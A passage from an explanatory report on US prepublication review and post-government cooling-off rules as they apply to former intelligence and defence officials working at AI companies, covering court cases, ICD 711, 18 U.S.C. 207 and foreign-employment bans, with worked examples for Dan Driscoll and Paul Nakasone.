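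The Fourth Circuit's *Alfred A. Knopf, Inc. v. Colby* (1975) set his finding aside. The judges held that courts should presume officials classify documents properly, so the government had to show only that a passage contained information of a kind that officials must classify, and that the information came from a document stamped as classified. The ruling helped authors by letting courts ask whether the information met the criteria for secrecy at all. But the judges also wrote that Marchetti had "effectively relinquished" his First Amendment rights over such information, although the same court had said three years earlier that he did not surrender his right of free speech by signing his secrecy agreement.

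The Supreme Court has considered prepublication review only once, in a case against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer. In 1977 Snepp published *Decent Interval*, a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam. He had promised in 1968 to publish nothing about the CIA without its approval, and he let officials believe that he would submit the manuscript. The government sued him for publishing without asking, although it accepted for the purposes of the lawsuit that the book contained no classified information.

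In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), six Supreme Court justices ruled for the government. They imposed a constructive trust on the profits from Snepp's book, which means the law treated him as if he had been holding the money for the government all along. He had to hand over the profits, including about $60,000 he had already received in advances, and submit his future writing for review. The majority reasoned that an author who relies on his own judgement may reveal something that the CIA, with its wider view, would have recognised as harmful. The CIA's director had testified that some foreign sources stopped working with the agency after Snepp's book "and others like it" came out.

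The justices dealt with the First Amendment in a footnote. They wrote that the agreement was a "reasonable means" of protecting a compelling interest in secrecy and in "the appearance of confidentiality", and that the CIA could have imposed reasonable restrictions on its employees even without an agreement. Much of the later law rests on this footnote, which the Court wrote without full briefing or oral argument.

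Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, joined by two colleagues. He argued that if Snepp had submitted the book, the CIA would have had to clear it unchanged, so none of the profits came from Snepp's failure to submit it. Stevens compared the promise to a clause that stops an employee from working for a competitor, which courts enforce only as far as is reasonable. He also warned that an agency could misuse review to delay a critical book or to press its author into changing more than secrecy required. The government had not asked for this remedy in its own right, and had told the Court that the lower court's remedy, which left it to seek punitive damages, appeared to be sufficient.

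Britain's House of Lords reached a similar result in *Attorney General v Blake* (2000). It let the Crown take about £90,000 in royalties that a publisher still owed to George Blake, an MI6 officer who had spied for the Soviet Union, although the information in his memoirs was no longer secret.

A constructive trust covers only money earned from the breach, so it works well against a memoir but badly against most writing at AI companies. A report published free on a company's website has no sales revenue, and the employee who wrote part of it earns the same salary as before. She has more reason to worry about losing her clearance or facing an injunction like Snepp's.

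### The challenge to the whole system

In 2019 five former officials asked a federal court to strike down the review rules of the CIA, the NSA, the Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the intelligence agencies. By the time the Fourth Circuit decided *Edgar v. Haines* in 2021, the defendants included Paul Nakasone as director of the NSA and David Cohen for the CIA, which he had briefly led as acting director. The plaintiffs sued both men in their official capacity, challenging the agencies' rules rather than accusing either man of personal wrongdoing. Both now work with AI companies and are subject to the kind of rules they were defending.

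Timothy Edgar, who had worked on intelligence policy at ODNI, submitted a book on surveillance in October 2016 and got it back in January 2017. The reviewers had made cuts, some of them to material about events after he left government. He accepted them all because he did not want to delay the book or spoil his relationship with the reviewers. Richard Immerman, also from ODNI, waited six months for a decision on his short history of the CIA. He appealed and eventually published roughly 80% of what the reviewers had first removed.

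Melvin Goodman had published nine books since leaving the CIA. Its reviewers usually took less than two months, but they took eleven months to review *Whistleblower at the CIA*. Goodman believed all their changes were meant to spare the agency embarrassment. Mark Fallon, formerly of the Defense Department, waited for review from January to August 2017 and said some of the cuts covered material from unclassified congressional reports. Anuradha Bhagwati, a former Marine officer, never submitted her memoir for review and worried that the department might punish her.

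The courts dismissed the case before these accounts had been tested with evidence. The Fourth Circuit compared review to a funnel that takes in a great deal of writing so that reviewers can remove a small amount of classified or sensitive information. On this view, a broad duty to submit is acceptable because submitted writing can still be published. The judges also accepted the lack of binding deadlines, because the agencies had set targets and slow reviews of a few books could not prove that the whole system was unconstitutional. They left open whether any particular delay was too long.

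The judges also held that the plaintiffs had knowingly waived their First Amendment right to challenge the submission requirement by signing their agreements. This goes well beyond *Knopf*, where the rights given up concerned classified information, because the duty to submit covers a great deal of writing that contains none. The judges also considered whether the rules were reasonable, so the waiver was not their only ground. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2022.

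### The present rule

In 2017 the House and Senate intelligence committees told ODNI to write a single policy for all the intelligence agencies by October 2018. That November the office said a policy was "forthcoming", the Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, signed the policy on 12 July 2024 as Intelligence Community Directive 711.

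The directive covers anyone who has ever had access to classified intelligence through an intelligence agency, including contractors and congressional staff. They must submit any "non-official material", meaning anything they did not produce for the US government, that might contain or derive from classified intelligence. Examples include books, scholarly papers, social media posts, presentations, panel remarks and résumés, so the duty can apply before a former official applies for a job at an AI company.

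Former officials can need review even for material they never publish. ODNI's *Clarification of Requirement Included in Intelligence Community Directive 711* (2025), which reproduces the directive, shows that the directive applies to material intended for "one or more individuals" without authorised access, including editors, co-authors and lawyers. A memo to a single uncleared manager can therefore need review, as can slides for an internal meeting. An improvised answer in the meeting probably does not, because the directive covers "products" that a person has prepared, but the promise of secrecy still applies. An agency would seldom learn that a former employee had skipped review for an internal memo, so compliance depends mostly on her conscience.

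The directive seems not to apply to people whose clearance came through another part of government, such as most of the State Department or the White House's own staff, as Goldsmith and Hathaway pointed out in Just Security's *The ODNI’s New and Disappointing Prepublication Review Process*. Dan Driscoll, the former Army Secretary now at OpenAI, may well come under the Defense Department's separate rules, which cover official information about military matters, national security and subjects "of significant concern" to the department.

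For the agencies it does cover, the directive sets these times:

| Step | Ordinary submission | Lengthy publication, such as a book |
|---|---|---|
| The agency refers the text to other agencies with an interest in it | Within 10 business days of receipt | Within 15 days |
| Those agencies reply | Within 15 business days of receipt | Within 45 days |
| The agency gives the author a single written answer | Within 30 business days of receipt | Within 90 days |
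| The author appeals against a denial | Within 60 business days of the denial | The same |
| The agency decides the appeal | Within 30 business days of receipt | The same |

The review deadlines are mostly goals. Agencies "shall strive" to finish on time, "to the maximum extent practicable", and shall make "every effort" to answer referrals. If a review takes more than 30 business days, the agency must tell the author why and send an update every four weeks, but the review can continue indefinitely. The only firm time limit in the process of reaching a decision is the one for the author's appeal. The 90-day target for books is also longer than some agencies' earlier goals. The CIA's general rule was 30 days and the NSA's goal was 25. In *Marchetti*, the judges thought 30 days was the longest that a prior restraint could reasonably take.

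Authors did gain some rights. Someone other than the original decision-maker must now hear appeals. At least half of the agencies' policies had previously offered no appeal, according to Just Security's *The New Intelligence Community Directive on Prepublication Review*, by writers from the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute. An agency may show the text only to people needed for the review, and must clearly mark which passages the author may publish, which need changes and which she may not disclose. It must record its reasons but does not have to share them with her.

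### The "fully-informed person"

The directive originally required authors to submit anything that "a fully-informed person granted access to covered intelligence" might reasonably think contained or was derived from classified intelligence. The two groups of critics interpreted this wording very differently.

Goldsmith and Hathaway considered the test impossible to apply. A former official may be certain, from what she has seen, that her article is harmless, but she cannot know what someone with access to everything the government knows would conclude. To be safe, she would have to submit nearly everything she writes about government. Goldsmith and Hathaway predicted that agencies would be overwhelmed with harmless articles, or that authors would make up their own interpretation of the rule or ignore it.

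Writers at the Brennan Center took "fully-informed" to describe someone familiar with the intelligence they had been given access to, not someone who knows every related fact. On that reading, the test was a major improvement on the old rules, under which ODNI, for instance, wanted to see anything that discussed national security. They thought it differed little from the standard Goldsmith and Hathaway had proposed, and urged the director to confirm this.

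The disagreement is about what review is for. If it exists to catch what the author cannot know, the test has to refer to someone who knows more than she does, so she cannot apply it herself. She can apply a test that refers only to what she knows, but it will miss the cases where she most needs a second opinion.

Haines issued a clarification on 17 January 2025, three days before the administration changed. An author who thinks her text is unclassified must still submit it if she also believes that "an informed intelligence professional might reasonably conclude otherwise". She need not submit it if she has a factual basis for believing that such a professional would not consider it classified, for example because it only repeats an official announcement. The professional may still know more than she does, but the test now depends on what she believes that person would conclude. Goldsmith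 and Hathaway called this a major improvement but thought it still vague enough to deter some lawful speech.

It is harder to tell whether the agencies comply. The directive gave them 180 days to revise their policies to match it, ordered them to keep searchable records of every submission, and required ODNI to audit each of them at least once every five years. Neither the records nor any audit appears to be public. New secrecy agreements must also match the directive, and people who signed older ones may ask to replace them. In 2026 the NSA could not give its inspector general a list of its agreements, so probably no one has checked them all.

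One recent dispute suggests that habits have not changed much, though the evidence is thin. In July 2026 NewsBusters, a conservative site that campaigns against what it sees as liberal media bias, reported that the CIA had told Zachary Young, a Navy veteran, to delete the whole manuscript of a book about his defamation case against CNN (Fondacaro, 2026, *CIA Demands Navy Vet Delete Entire Manuscript for Book Detailing of CNN Trial*). Later that month, *CIA Issues Contradictory Letters Shooting Down CNN Defamation Tell-All Book* (Fondacaro, 2026) reported that the agency's letters about the book contradicted each other. If that is accurate, it seems inconsistent with a rule that calls for a single answer marking which portions the author may publish.

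### A report due in two weeks

Suppose a former NSA analyst who left three years ago now tests models at an AI company. In two weeks the company will publish a report on how well its newest model can break into computer systems, and she will write it with three colleagues who have no clearances.

She first has to sort the contents by where they come from. The test results belong to the company, and she has good factual grounds for believing they are unclassified, so they need no review. Neither does a paragraph about a state-backed hacking group, which only repeats a published government advisory. But she also wants to write that the model now works about as fast as a capable foreign intelligence service. Although the sentence names nobody and she thinks it is unclassified, her sense of how fast such services work comes from years of reading intercepted messages. A former colleague might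 reasonably object to it, so she has to submit it. If she designed some of the tests around what she remembers those hackers finding difficult, she should ask about the tests as well.

She must do this before her co-authors read the sentence, not just before the company publishes it. If the four of them are drafting in a shared online document, typing the sentence there discloses it. She can't show it to the company's lawyer to ask whether it needs review, because the directive bars her from showing unreviewed material to lawyers. She can describe the problem to the lawyer in general terms, or ask the NSA.

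A former employee submits the text to the last intelligence agency that employed her, even if the information came from another agency. She will probably want to include the surrounding pages so that the reviewers understand the context. Those pages are the company's confidential work, so she needs its permission to send them. The company may hesitate to show an unpublished report to an agency that could also be a customer, though the limits on who may see a submission offer some reassurance.

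If the NSA's reviewers think that the CIA has an interest in the sentence, they have ten business days, or two weeks, just to refer it, and the CIA then has another fifteen business days to reply. The target for a final answer is 30 business days, or about six weeks. Agencies must handle short, time-sensitive requests "as expeditiously as practicable", but the examples are letters to the editor and some oral statements. A single sentence might qualify, though a forty-page technical report probably would not.

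If she still has no answer on the publication date, the company can postpone the report, leave the sentence out, or ask someone who has never held a clearance and has not seen her draft to write the comparison from public sources. If it prints her sentence without approval, she will have broken her duty, as Snepp did, even if the reviewers later find nothing classified in it. Removing her name from the report would not change that.

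If approval arrives, it covers only the text she sent. If she makes the comparison more specific at a colleague's request, she has to submit the new version to the agency. The company also may not advertise the report as checked by the NSA, because approval doesn't mean the agency endorses the report or confirms that its contents are true.

Most of the trouble comes from starting late. The company could have asked her a month or two earlier to submit the few passages she was likely to need, and given the rest of the threat analysis to someone else from the start.

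### What review catches and what it costs

The author needs someone at the agency to read her draft because she cannot know what the agency is doing now. She may not know, for instance, that the NSA has begun an operation that would fail if a foreign service learned how closely anyone had timed its work.

Approval also protects the author. Under the old rules, an agency could clear a manuscript and later punish its author for a secret the reviewers had missed. Directive 711 forbids intelligence agencies to take administrative action against someone for publishing material the agencies approved. It cannot bind the Justice Department, which "would likely consider" the approval before deciding whether to prosecute. Goldsmith and Hathaway call the process, for all its faults, a kind of safe harbour, because an author who skips review remains personally responsible for every classified fact in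 her text.

Nobody outside the agencies can tell how often reviewers find a real secret. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, whose lawyers helped represent the plaintiffs in *Edgar*, tried with the American Civil Liberties Union to obtain basic figures under freedom-of-information law, and concluded that many agencies did not have them. The Institute also argues that review has never stopped deliberate leakers, who do not submit their manuscripts, and that the threat of punishment does more than review to prevent accidental disclosures. The point about leakers is plainly right, but the threat of punishment makes authors careful only about risks they recognize.

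The limited evidence suggests that reviewers remove too much at first. The CIA dropped about half of its demands over Marchetti's book before the trial, and Immerman got four-fifths of the cuts to his text reversed on appeal. Both men contested the cuts, so their cases may not be typical. But Edgar accepted cuts he thought were wrong, and authors like him are not counted in these figures.

Delay affects more people than any other fault in prepublication review. By 2022 the CIA estimated that reviewing a book would take more than a year, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute. The Brennan Center found that referrals between agencies are a major cause, because an agency has little reason to hurry a review that another agency sent it. A historian may be able to wait, but an analyst at an AI company is usually writing about a model that the company will replace within months, so her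 analysis may be useless by the time the reviewers clear it.

A slow process also gives politicians an opportunity to interfere. John Bolton, national security adviser in the first Trump administration, wrote *The Room Where It Happened*, a memoir highly critical of the president. A career information security specialist and a colleague spent hundreds of hours on successive drafts. The specialist also went through the manuscript line by line with Bolton and concluded that it no longer contained classified information. According to the Brennan Center, officials at the National Security Council and the White House Counsel's Office then told her not to issue a final decision, and a political appointee who had never carried out such a review began another one.

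Bolton published in June 2020 without written approval. The Justice Department sued, but a judge declined to block the book, which was already in wide circulation. In June 2021, under a new president, the department dropped the lawsuit. Reviewers could delay the book without identifying a secret because they had no deadline. Directive 711 now requires reviews to be "free from political or policy bias", but it does not bar political appointees from taking part. The directive probably would not have applied to Bolton, because his review took place entirely within the White House.

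Some authors decide not to write at all. Edgar said that the prospect of review had kept him from writing some pieces and changed how he wrote others, and Fallon had turned down offers to write on matters of public concern. The judges in *Edgar* accepted that this was a real injury that gave the plaintiffs the right to sue, but ruled against them on everything else. Other authors ignore the rule, as Bhagwati did. Goldsmith and Hathaway report that many people do so because the process is cumbersome and unpredictable. Those authors lose both the second reader and the protection that review provides.

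Prepublication review deters some people from entering government. A Brennan Center author declined a national security post because of lifelong review. An AI researcher whose career depends on publishing quickly would have at least as much reason to refuse.

### The Knight Institute's proposals

In March 2022 Jameel Jaffer and colleagues at the Knight First Amendment Institute set out ten proposals for the president and Congress. More than two years later the directive adopted some of them in part:

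| Proposal | Directive 711, with the 2025 clarification |
|---|---|
| Review only people who have held Top Secret clearance with SCI access, and only for ten years after they leave government | Applies for life to anyone who has had access to classified intelligence |
| Require only texts reasonably likely to contain or derive from classified information that the author learned in government | Similar, but without the condition that the author learned the information in government |
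| Answer within 3 days for texts under 1,500 words, 14 days for up to 10,000 words and 30 days for longer ones | Targets of 30 business days, or 90 days for lengthy publications |
| If the agency is late, bar it from punishing the author for not completing review, and let her obtain a court order for a decision within seven days | No equivalent |
| Remove only properly classified information that the author learned in government | Agencies may also ask for the removal of unclassified information that a law or regulation restricts |
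| Give the author reasons | Agencies must record reasons but need not share them |
| Decide appeals in the same time as the first review | Target of 30 business days |
| Make the government go to court quickly if the author contests a decision, and have judges weigh the public interest | No equivalent; the author has to sue |
| Publish policies, statistics and audit results | Policies are public; statistics go to ODNI, which oversees audits |
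| Give the agencies dedicated money for review | No equivalent; only Congress can provide this |

The ten-year limit has attracted the most support. Goldsmith and Hathaway endorse it, with possible exceptions for especially sensitive programmes, and so does the Brennan Center paper. Former officials would still be barred from disclosing secrets, and those past the limit could still submit their work voluntarily to get the protection of review. The limit would relieve many retired officials of the duty to submit and let reviewers concentrate on people who left recently. But it would do little for AI companies, because the people they hire, like Nakasone and Driscoll, tend to have left government recently.

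Deadlines would change much more for them. Under the Institute's schedule, the analyst would have an answer about her sentence within three days, and about a 9,000-word report within fourteen. But a reviewer who has three days to consult two other agencies may miss a secret, or may refuse anything doubtful as a precaution. To address this, the Institute proposes reviewing far fewer people and paying for more reviewers, so its deadlines are realistic only if Congress accepts those changes too.

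If the agency missed its deadline, the Institute would bar it from punishing an author for failing to complete review. The government could not take her earnings, as it took Snepp's, or revoke her clearance on that ground, but it could still prosecute her if the text contained classified information. Some reformers would go further and treat the agency's silence as approval. That would give agencies a much stronger reason to answer on time, but a secret could be published because a reviewer was away.

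## Cooling-off rules: which jobs and contacts are forbidden, and for how long

Cooling-off rules limit whom former officials may contact for a new employer and, in a few cases, whose money they may accept. Most of the American rules are meant to stop former officials from contacting old colleagues on the new employer's behalf. Secrecy agreements and prepublication review separately limit what former officials may reveal.

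The main rules are in section 207 of the federal criminal code (18 U.S.C. 207), which mostly forbids former officials from contacting the government on someone else's behalf in order to influence it. Three narrower laws add to it: section 1045 of the defence authorisation act for 2018, the Procurement Integrity Act, and 50 U.S.C. 3073a, which applies to former intelligence staff.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What they may not do | How long | Penalty |
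|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 U.S.C. 207(a)(1) | All former officers and employees of the executive branch | Contact any federal agency or court for someone else about a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they took a personal and substantial part | Permanently | Up to 1 year in prison, or 5 if wilful; fines; civil penalties |
| 207(a)(2) | The same people | Make the same kind of contact about specific matters pending under their responsibility in their last year | 2 years | Same |
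| 207(c) | Senior officials, including generals and admirals | Contact their former department or agency for someone else to seek any official action | 1 year | Same |
| 207(d) | The vice president, cabinet members and the most senior White House staff | Contact their former department, or top presidential appointees anywhere in the executive branch, for the same purpose | 2 years | Same |
| 207(f) | Everyone under 207(c) and (d), plus members of Congress and their senior staff | Represent, aid or advise a foreign government or political party in order to influence an American agency | 1 year | Same |
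| Section 1045 | Generals, admirals and senior civilians who left the Defense Department after 12 December 2017 | Lobby senior officials about defence matters | 1 or 2 years, by rank | None |
| Procurement Integrity Act | Officials who held certain roles in a contract worth more than $10 million, or personally took certain decisions on one | Accept pay from the contractor | 1 year | Civil penalty of up to $50,000, before inflation adjustments, plus twice the pay |
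| 50 U.S.C. 3073a, permanent bar | Intelligence staff in posts that their agency has designated as sensitive | Do security work for the governments of six named countries, or for organisations that those governments control or mainly finance | Permanently | Up to 5 years in prison; fines |
| 50 U.S.C. 3073a, temporary bar | The same people | Do such work for any other foreign government | 30 months | Same |

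Section 207 does not cover many of the people AI companies want to hire. Contractors' employees fall outside it because they are not government employees, and the criminal code exempts enlisted members of the armed forces, who do a good deal of the NSA's technical work. Of the laws in the table, only 3073a covers contractors' employees.

The two bars on specific matters also cover only matters that involved identifiable parties when the official dealt with them, such as a contract with Anthropic. They normally do not cover a policy on how every agency should buy AI models, though such a policy may be worth more to Anthropic than any single contract. A middle-ranking official could help write the policy, join the company, and then lobby her old colleagues to change it. The one-year bar on contacting a former department would not stop her, because it applies only to senior officials.

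### What most of the rules leave open

Section 207 does not stop a former official from taking a job. An AI company could hire a senior NSA official the week after she left. On her first day she could tell the sales team which office holds the budget, what objections its head usually raises and how to word an offer, provided she disclosed no classified information or confidential bidding information. She could sit on the board that approves the offer and own shares that rise if it succeeds. But for a year she could not sign the covering letter, phone the office or attend the meeting where her colleagues present the offer. Even sitting there silently might count as an appearance.

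She could sometimes speak to the agency herself. Section 207 allows former officials to give an agency purely scientific or technical information under procedures the agency accepts, so she might be able to explain how a model handles malicious code, though not why the agency should buy it. The section also allows testimony under oath and, as an exception to the one-year bar, unpaid statements based on special knowledge.

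The lobbying ban on former members of Congress has an even larger gap, because it covers only contacts with Congress. Jon Tester, who sits on Anthropic's advisory council, left the Senate in January 2025 and may not lobby Congress for anyone until January 2027. But he could have lobbied the Pentagon, whose spending his subcommittee oversaw, as soon as he left.

The Procurement Integrity Act bars some officials from taking a job with a contractor by banning the pay. For a year, someone who served in a role such as contracting officer or programme manager on a contract worth more than $10 million may not be paid by the contractor as an employee, officer, director or consultant. The same applies to someone who personally decided to award such a contract. The year runs from the role or the decision, so part of it may have passed by the time the official leaves. The official may still work for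 a division or affiliate of the contractor that does not make similar products. This exception is useful at a conglomerate, but less so at an AI company whose divisions mostly sell the same models.

The act covers only people close to a particular purchase. A chief who set the agency's strategy, and whose approval her subordinates wanted, may never have held any of the listed roles.

Congress allows so much because a ban on whole categories of job would make it harder to recruit skilled people to government, and because much of what they know is ordinary expertise. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, described the usual compromise, in which officials may not represent others on matters they worked on, and senior officials may not represent others before their old agencies on any matter for one or two years.

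### How section 1045 differs

Section 1045 departs from that compromise. In January 2018, the law firm Covington & Burling warned defence contractors on its blog, Inside Political Law (2018), that the section prohibited both "lobbying contacts" and behind-the-scenes "lobbying activities" with respect to the Defense Department. On that reading, a retired general could not even help his new colleagues prepare a pitch to the department.

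The Department of Defense settled on a narrower reading in *Prohibition of Lobbying Activity by Former DoD Senior Officials* (2020). Former senior officials may not contact certain officials inside the department to influence them, but they may help colleagues prepare to do so. They may not lobby officials outside the department, such as those in the White House, about a matter to which the department is a party, or do background work for that lobbying. Oddly, this means a retired general at OpenAI may help write a pitch to the Pentagon but may not do research for a pitch to the White House about the same Pentagon contract.

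Section 1045 is still stricter than section 207(c) in some respects. Its ban lasts two years for three- and four-star officers and Senate-confirmed civilians, among others, and one year for lower-ranking generals and admirals. It also covers the whole Defense Department. Under section 207(c), the Office of Government Ethics can treat parts of a department as separate agencies for many senior staff, so a retired admiral could contact the Army on a company's behalf, whereas section 1045 forbids him to lobby the Army's leaders.

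In other respects it is looser. It covers contact with the president, White House staff, generals, admirals and political appointees, but not with colonels or career civil servants, who run many purchases. It also allows a former official to submit a bid in response to a public notice, answer a written request for information, and communicate as an existing contract requires, though section 207 may still forbid those contacts.

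Section 1045 has no penalty. The department lets "an appropriate official" decide whether a violation should affect a person's position or a purchase. A dispute over the two readings is therefore unlikely to reach a court, but a cautious company may follow the stricter one anyway.

IDA found section 1045 the most problematic of the provisions it reviewed. It argued that the limit on background work has little to do with stopping former officials from exerting improper influence, and that the limit on contacts outside the department covers many offices where they have no old colleagues. The second criticism is hard to answer. The first depends on what counts as influence. A well-informed memo doesn't put pressure on an official the way a call from a former boss does, but a company that hires a general's former colleague still gains an advantage if it learns what that general wants to hear.

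### Work for foreign governments

The strictest rule concerns foreign governments. The case of three Americans who ran unlicensed hacking operations in the United Arab Emirates shows the problem it addresses. Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke first worked there for an American contractor that had an export licence. In 2016 an Emirati company, which press reports identified as DarkMatter, offered them higher pay, and they joined it as senior managers. Prosecutors said the operations benefited the Emirati government and the men's team built tools that could break into a smartphone without its owner clicking on anything. In 2021 the men paid to settle the case, gave up their clearances and accepted a lifetime ban on obtaining new American ones.

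No cooling-off rule barred the job. From 2014 to 2022, former intelligence staff who worked for a foreign government in their first two years after leaving only had to report it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Foreign Government Employment by Armed Services Retirees* (2023). In March 2022, six months after the settlement, Congress replaced the reporting duty with a 30-month ban, and that December it added the permanent ban.

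The rules in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, as Congress amended them in December 2024, apply to people in a "covered intelligence position", a post that an agency head has designated because of its access to especially sensitive information. Directive 712, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Requirements for Certain Employment Activities by Former Intelligence Community Employees*, tells agency heads to consider whether the post requires Top Secret clearance with SCI access, whether it involves especially restricted programmes, and whether access is ongoing or limited to a single briefing. Agencies must warn staff about the rules and give them 30 to 60 days to opt out of a covered post. Someone who takes such a post must agree in writing to report later foreign work.

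The law forbids these people to take "covered post-service employment". The definition has two parts:

1. The person works for, represents, advises or provides services to a foreign government, or to any organisation whose activities a foreign government supervises, directs, controls, finances or subsidises, directly or indirectly, "in whole or in major part".
2. The work relates to national security, intelligence, the military or internal security.

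The bar on working for the governments of China, Russia, North Korea, Iran, Cuba and Syria is permanent. For every other foreign government, including close allies, it lasts 30 months from the day the person leaves the covered post. The duty to report such work has no end date, so a former officer who advises the British government on intelligence twenty years after leaving still has to tell her old agency when she accepts the job and every year after that. An agency must revoke the clearance of anyone who knowingly and wilfully fails to report.

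The 2024 amendment made the law milder. The earlier wording, which Directive 712 still contains, arguably applied the security condition only to advice and services, and so covered any employment by a foreign state company. Congress moved the condition so that it clearly applies to every kind of work. It also changed the test for waivers, which officially permit what a rule forbids. The directive requires the Director of National Intelligence to find that a waiver is necessary to advance national security or, for the six named countries, that refusing it would do grave harm to intelligence operations. The head of the former employee's agency may now grant one after finding only that it "will not harm" national security. The Department of Energy's *Reporting Requirements for Former DOE-IN Employees*, a notice to former staff of its intelligence office, already uses the new test but also refers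 readers to the directive, which contains the old one.

A waiver lasts up to five years, and the agency can renew it. Time under a waiver does not count toward the ban, so someone who obtains a one-year waiver six months after leaving still has 24 months of the ban left when the waiver ends.

If the three men in the Emirates had left designated posts under the present law, they would have needed a waiver to take their jobs there in the first 30 months. After that they could have taken the jobs as long as they reported them, though they would still have needed the export licence.

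### Could the ban reach someone at an American AI company?

The ban does not stop a former CIA officer from joining OpenAI or Anthropic, which are American companies. It may still limit her work there, because AI companies sell to foreign governments and take money from their investment funds.

Sales to foreign governments are more likely to be a problem. Suppose her post was a covered one and she joins OpenAI six months after leaving the CIA. Protecting the company's own network is not a service to a foreign government, even if a British ministry is one of its customers. But if OpenAI sends her to London to help the Ministry of Defence use its models to analyse intelligence, she is providing intelligence-related services to a foreign government. It probably doesn't matter that OpenAI pays her, because the definition covers "any provision of advice or services". When an agency tells Congress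 about a waiver, it must also name both the employer and the recipient of the services, which suggests that Congress expected them to differ. On this reading, she needs a waiver for the London work for another two years.

It is less clear what happens if she helps build a model that the company later sells to several governments. Her work would then reach a foreign ministry only through a product that anyone can buy, and it would be hard to call that a service to the ministry.

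Investment is less likely to trigger the ban, at least for the largest companies. The Abu Dhabi state-backed fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, and the state investment funds of Qatar and Singapore have invested in Anthropic. These are minority stakes among many, so it would be hard to argue that a foreign government finances either company "in major part". But the law doesn't specify what percentage counts as "major", or whether to measure a government's share of the capital, the revenue or a particular project. A start-up that raised most of its money from one Gulf fund could be covered, as could a data-centre company that serves an American AI company but is controlled by a foreign government. A former officer who ran security for such a data centre would be at much greater risk of breaching the ban than one who worked at the American company's head office.

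The law allows a former employee to ask her agency for a written opinion on whether a proposed job is covered by the restriction, though the agency does not have to give one. An AI company that plans to use her on foreign contracts would be wise to have her ask before she starts.

Retired career officers of the armed forces face a further limit because they can still be recalled to duty and remain office holders under the Constitution. According to the Congressional Research Service, they need approval from the head of their service and the Secretary of State before taking a civil job with any foreign government, however long ago they retired. If they take such a job without approval, the Defense Department reduces their retired pay by the amount they earned. It also expects them to check whether a foreign employer that looks private is under state control.

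### Dan Driscoll, month by month

Driscoll's cooling-off periods began when he stepped down as Army Secretary in September 2026. That job is paid on the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for top appointees, so the one-year bar in section 207(c) applies to him. For people on that scale, the law does not allow parts of a department to count as separate agencies, so the bar covers the whole Defense Department. Section 1045 also applies to him for two years because he was a Senate-confirmed appointee.

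| Period | What he may do for OpenAI | What he may not do |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 to September 2027 | Take the salary; explain how the Army buys software; help draft an offer to the Pentagon; lobby Congress; discuss general AI policy with the White House | Contact anyone in the Defense Department to seek a decision; lobby senior officials elsewhere about a defence contract, or do background work for that lobbying; help a foreign government influence an American agency |
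| September 2027 to September 2028 | Also contact colonels and career civil servants in the department, and help foreign governments deal with American agencies | Lobby the department's generals, admirals and political appointees; lobby senior officials elsewhere about defence contracts, or do background work for that lobbying |
| From September 2028 | Also lobby the department's leaders, and lobby others about its contracts | Contact any agency about specific matters in which he took a personal and substantial part |

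The permanent bar in the last row applies from the start. Until September 2028, he also may not contact any agency about specific matters that were pending under his responsibility in his last year as secretary.

The restriction in the first row still allows many contacts. In November 2026 Driscoll could not call an Army captain to recommend an OpenAI product, but he could ask the congressional committees that fund the Army to set aside more money for commercial AI. He could also urge the White House to make all agencies buy commercial software, since the Defense Department does not treat a matter as its own just because the department might benefit. He championed that policy as secretary, but neither bar on specific matters covers general policy.

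The bar on helping foreign governments is especially important in his role because OpenAI announced that he would focus particularly on work with American allies. He may show an allied defence ministry how to use the company's models, but until September 2027 he may not advise it on how to persuade the State Department to approve an export.

Several points depend on facts that are not public:

- OpenAI signed an agreement in February 2026 covering the Pentagon's classified networks, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Names Dan Driscoll to National Security Role, Reuters Reports* (2026) mentioned. A department-wide agreement would not normally fall under the Army Secretary. If he took a substantial part in it anyway, he can never contact the government about it for OpenAI. If the Army had its own OpenAI contracts during his last year, he cannot do so about those until September 2028.
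- If he personally awarded OpenAI a contract worth more than $10 million, the Procurement Integrity Act would forbid him to take its pay for a year after the decision. Army secretaries rarely make such awards themselves, so this is unlikely.
- He also served as acting director of the ATF, the Justice Department's firearms bureau, according to Nitzberg (2026), in *Former Trump Army secretary lands new job at tech company*. If he still held that post in his last year, the one-year bar could cover the Justice Department as well.
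- Rogelberg recounts that he helped to broker talks on ending the war between Russia and Ukraine. A separate part of section 207 forbids people who took part in a treaty negotiation in their last year to use restricted information from it to advise anyone on the same talks for a year. That would bind him only if the agreement in question were a treaty requiring the Senate's consent.

### Paul Nakasone, month by month

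Nakasone's cooling-off periods are over. He handed over the NSA and Cyber Command in February 2024 and joined OpenAI's board that June. As a four-star general, he faced the one-year bar on contacting his former agencies and the two-year lobbying bar in section 1045. Both periods start when an officer formally retires, after using up any remaining leave. Generals often have weeks or months of leave left, so his restrictions may have ended somewhat later than a count from February would suggest.

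From June 2024 to at least February 2025, he could vote on OpenAI's decisions, take a director's pay and advise the company on how to stop spies, but he could not ask anyone at the NSA or Cyber Command for an official decision on OpenAI's behalf. He could probably have accepted an NSA briefing on a threat to the company if he only listened. If he had asked the agency to give OpenAI more help, he would have been seeking official action.

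The one-year bar ended in February 2025, or by about May if he had taken three months' leave. He could then contact career officials at the NSA, but section 1045 still kept him from lobbying generals and political appointees across the Defense Department until at least February 2026. OpenAI won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in June 2025, while that ban was in force. Under the Defense Department's reading of section 1045, he could have discussed the offer in the boardroom and helped improve it, as long as he did not lobby the officials deciding on it. Nothing public suggests that he broke any of these rules.

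The list of covered intelligence posts is not public, but it almost certainly included the NSA director's. If so, his 30-month bar on security work for foreign governments began when he left the post, not when he retired from the Army, and ran until August 2026. Before then he would have needed a waiver to advise, for instance, the Emirati government on protecting a data centre that OpenAI planned to use. Since then he has only had to report such work, though as a retired general he would still need official approval to be employed by a foreign government.

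By December 2026, Nakasone may lobby the NSA's director on OpenAI's behalf about a new contract, but not about any contract or investigation in which he took a substantial part while in office. He will always need a waiver to do security work for any of the six named countries.

### The British rules

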